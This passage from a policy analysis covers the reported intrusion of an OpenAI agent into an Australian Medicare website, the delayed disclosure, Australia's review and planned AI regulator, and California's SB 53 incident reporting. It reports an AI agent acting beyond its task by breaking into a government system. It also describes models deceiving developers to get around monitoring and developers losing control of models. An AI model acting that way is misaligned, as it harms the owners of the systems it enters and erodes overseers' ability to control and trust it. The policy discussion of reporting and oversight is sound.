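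OpenAI had better ways to reach the government. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's Sam Altman about a week before the government received formal notice, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news article reposted by HeadTopics.

The government was also slow. Its systems had missed the intrusion, and Services Australia took four days after reading the email to alert the Signals Directorate, whose job includes warning others. Australia had joined a warning about AI-powered attacks on 23 June, according to Insurance Business' *Australia's spy agency co-signs an urgent AI cyber warning* (2026). It did not yet know that an AI agent had been inside a government website four days earlier. In 2024, auditors had called Services Australia's arrangements for cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to Information Age's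 *govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*.

### The hearing in Sydney

OpenAI gave evidence to a parliamentary inquiry into AI in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to appear, and the company sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who began with an apology. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* quotes him as saying that OpenAI's response was "not good enough" and that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He described the breach as accidental and "not super sophisticated".

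Kwon said that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and keep them updated. The company was also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and would add monitoring during the training of new models. He supported mandatory reporting of breaches, which was an easy concession because a reporting duty burdens a developer much less than limits on what it may train, and OpenAI had just promised to do the same voluntarily.

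Members of parliament learned more from documents than from the apology. In answer to a written question from the inquiry, the Australian Federal Police said they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Senator Fatima Payman requested the government's correspondence, and on 23 November the minister responsible for Services Australia released almost 100 pages. They showed that the government had delayed and that its staff had worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. The inquiry does not appear to have published findings by early December.

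### What the delay did to the event

On a narrow reading, the Medicare case nearly meets Birkland's condition that policymakers and the public learn of an event at the same time, because the first officials knew only 13 days before everyone else. But both groups learned of the intrusion about three months after it happened, and they learned of it from OpenAI, whose agent had carried it out.

By the time Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach, there was no emergency for the public to follow. He said in the same remarks that there was no evidence of wider compromise, so Australians learned of the breach and its apparently harmless ending together, without the days of uncertainty that had kept people watching Three Mile Island. OpenAI had also had weeks to prepare its explanation that its models had been looking up answers and "took actions we did not intend".

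The delay, however, created a separate grievance that was much easier to explain than the agent's behaviour. Politicians could say that OpenAI should have given notice sooner without having an opinion about the agent's intentions. Albanese said he had told Altman it took "way too long", and called the form of the notice unacceptable. In Stone's terms this is a story of carelessness, and it suggested an obvious remedy, earlier notification, as the Soviet Union's silence had after Chernobyl.

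The late announcement may even have drawn more attention than a prompt one would have. In June, before the Hugging Face break-in, officials could easily have treated the intrusion as an ordinary website flaw. Albanese announced it in New York during the UN General Assembly, on the day Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei briefed the Security Council. By then, several AI incidents had made the intrusion look like part of a pattern.

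The Medicare intrusion exposed no known personal records, so the amount of harm doesn't explain the reaction. Australians had lived through far worse breaches. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists several, including the 2022 theft of about 9.7 million people's data from the insurer Medibank. But the Medicare intrusion was new, and it involved an institution that nearly every Australian uses. Many people were also already uneasy about AI. In an August survey by JWS Research, 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity.

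### What Australia did next

The government could act immediately on its own systems, as the Pentagon had after hackers embarrassed it in 1997. By 29 September, ministers had ordered departments to check the security of outdated computers, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* gives the deadline as March 2027.

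The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a rapid review. PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, published on 24 September, describe the cause as "mis-aligned activity" by a non-public model. The British ministers' letter of April, by contrast, had discussed only criminals. The review was to examine whether Australia's laws and arrangements were fit to prepare for and respond to "a cyber incident involving AI", and would inform a wider review of crisis management.

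On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), from a site that tracks AI incidents, quotes several of them. One is for the government to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that would include misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. Another is to protect developers who report near misses.

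A third suggests options for criminal law, including an offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model, which would apply to a developer that did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. This would avoid a difficulty in this case, where no person at OpenAI had decided to break into the site. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

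Albanese also announced a regulator that could impose "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists six proposed duties for companies with the most advanced models:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation
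- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- publish safety and security frameworks
- adapt as standards change

The government planned to introduce legislation in 2027, but Piper Alderman points out that there was no draft law, start date or threshold for deciding which models the rules would cover. The opposition welcomed the proposed safeguards, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*, so the politics were much more favourable than in Washington.

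The review's full report has not been published, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Marles said the review showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections", which is hard to reconcile with an intrusion that went unnoticed until the agent's developer reported it. A government that is itself the victim has good reason to fix its systems, but also a reason to keep the most embarrassing findings private.

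On the three-step scale, loss of control in Australia had reached "discussed". The review examined the government's arrangements, but its published recommendations contain no estimate of how likely a loss of control is or how badly it would affect the country. By early December there was no public sign of a revised crisis plan or a named lead for an AI system that nobody controls. Australia has a coordinator for major cyber incidents, who could take charge if an agent broke into a hospital. But in September the coordinator heard nothing for nine days after OpenAI's email, so the immediate weakness was in notifying the person responsible.

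*Cyber Security Legislative Package*, an earlier set of recommendations on Australian security law, had already suggested the missing steps. It asked the government to list "AI crises" alongside terrorist attacks, floods and bushfires in an official explanation of the law. It also called for a national risk assessment that would cover future risks from AI. If that assessment covered loss of control, it would move Australia to the second step.

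### What California requires developers to report

Australia can look to California for a working example of mandatory reports. Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the agency that coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. The law recognises four kinds:

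- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, leads to actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour

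The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved the company's internal use of a model.

The office reviews the reports and may send them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. From 2027 it must also publish an anonymised summary each year. It cannot order a developer to shut down a model, and the law does not require it to write a plan for an AI emergency. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from the largest developers.

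The Medicare intrusion would probably not have qualified, because nobody was hurt and the published accounts do not describe the agent deceiving OpenAI. If it had qualified, the report would have been due around 26 August, about two weeks before OpenAI's actual email. But the report would have gone to California, and the law would not have required the state to tell Australia.

### Whether reports can become indicators

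AI policymakers lack the kind of running count that influenza planners had. Mandatory reports could provide one, which would let officials respond to a trend without having to agree that any one event was a warning of catastrophe.

California's threshold is too high for this purpose. Apart from its provision on deception, the law counts an incident only if it has hurt someone or caused large losses. The state could therefore report zero incidents in a year with hundreds of intrusions like the Australian one. This is like counting influenza outbreaks only once they have become large. Australia's proposal to include misaligned behaviour and near misses would produce far more useful numbers, if the law gave each term a single definition.

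A lower threshold would also make the count depend on how hard companies looked for incidents. OpenAI's review uncovered months of old incidents at once, so a chart of reports by filing date would have shown a surge when the main change was in searching. Regulators could reduce this problem by recording when each incident happened as well as when the developer found it, and by asking how many hours agents had worked in the same period, so that they could compare incident rates. OpenAI's review, which goes back to November 2025, could start such a record if the company released the results in a consistent form.

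Companies that search hardest for problems would also report the most, and they might then look worse than careless competitors, which is why those who report need protection. Australian law already limits how the government can use information that companies volunteer about cyber incidents, and the review suggested something similar for AI. An older model is the confidential system NASA has run since 1976 for reporting near misses in American aviation. The regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. The protection need not extend to a developer that finds a breach and does not report it.

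Emergency planners would need more than numbers to know what to prepare for. Independent Australia's *AI near misses*, an opinion article, argues that the public should be able to see what went wrong, who noticed, who acted and whether the fix worked. Knowing whether the fix worked is closer to what Kingdon called feedback, and it would help officials decide whether they could rely on developers to contain their own systems.

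Confidential reporting can give officials earlier warning of incidents while removing some of the shocks that make them act. If a rule had required OpenAI to notify Canberra privately in August, Services Australia could have repaired its website a month earlier, but the public might have heard only that one unnamed company had reported one incident. Albanese would have had less to be angry about and perhaps less support for a regulator. Publishing individual cases promptly, once the victims have repaired their systems, would preserve more of the pressure to act than publishing an annual total.
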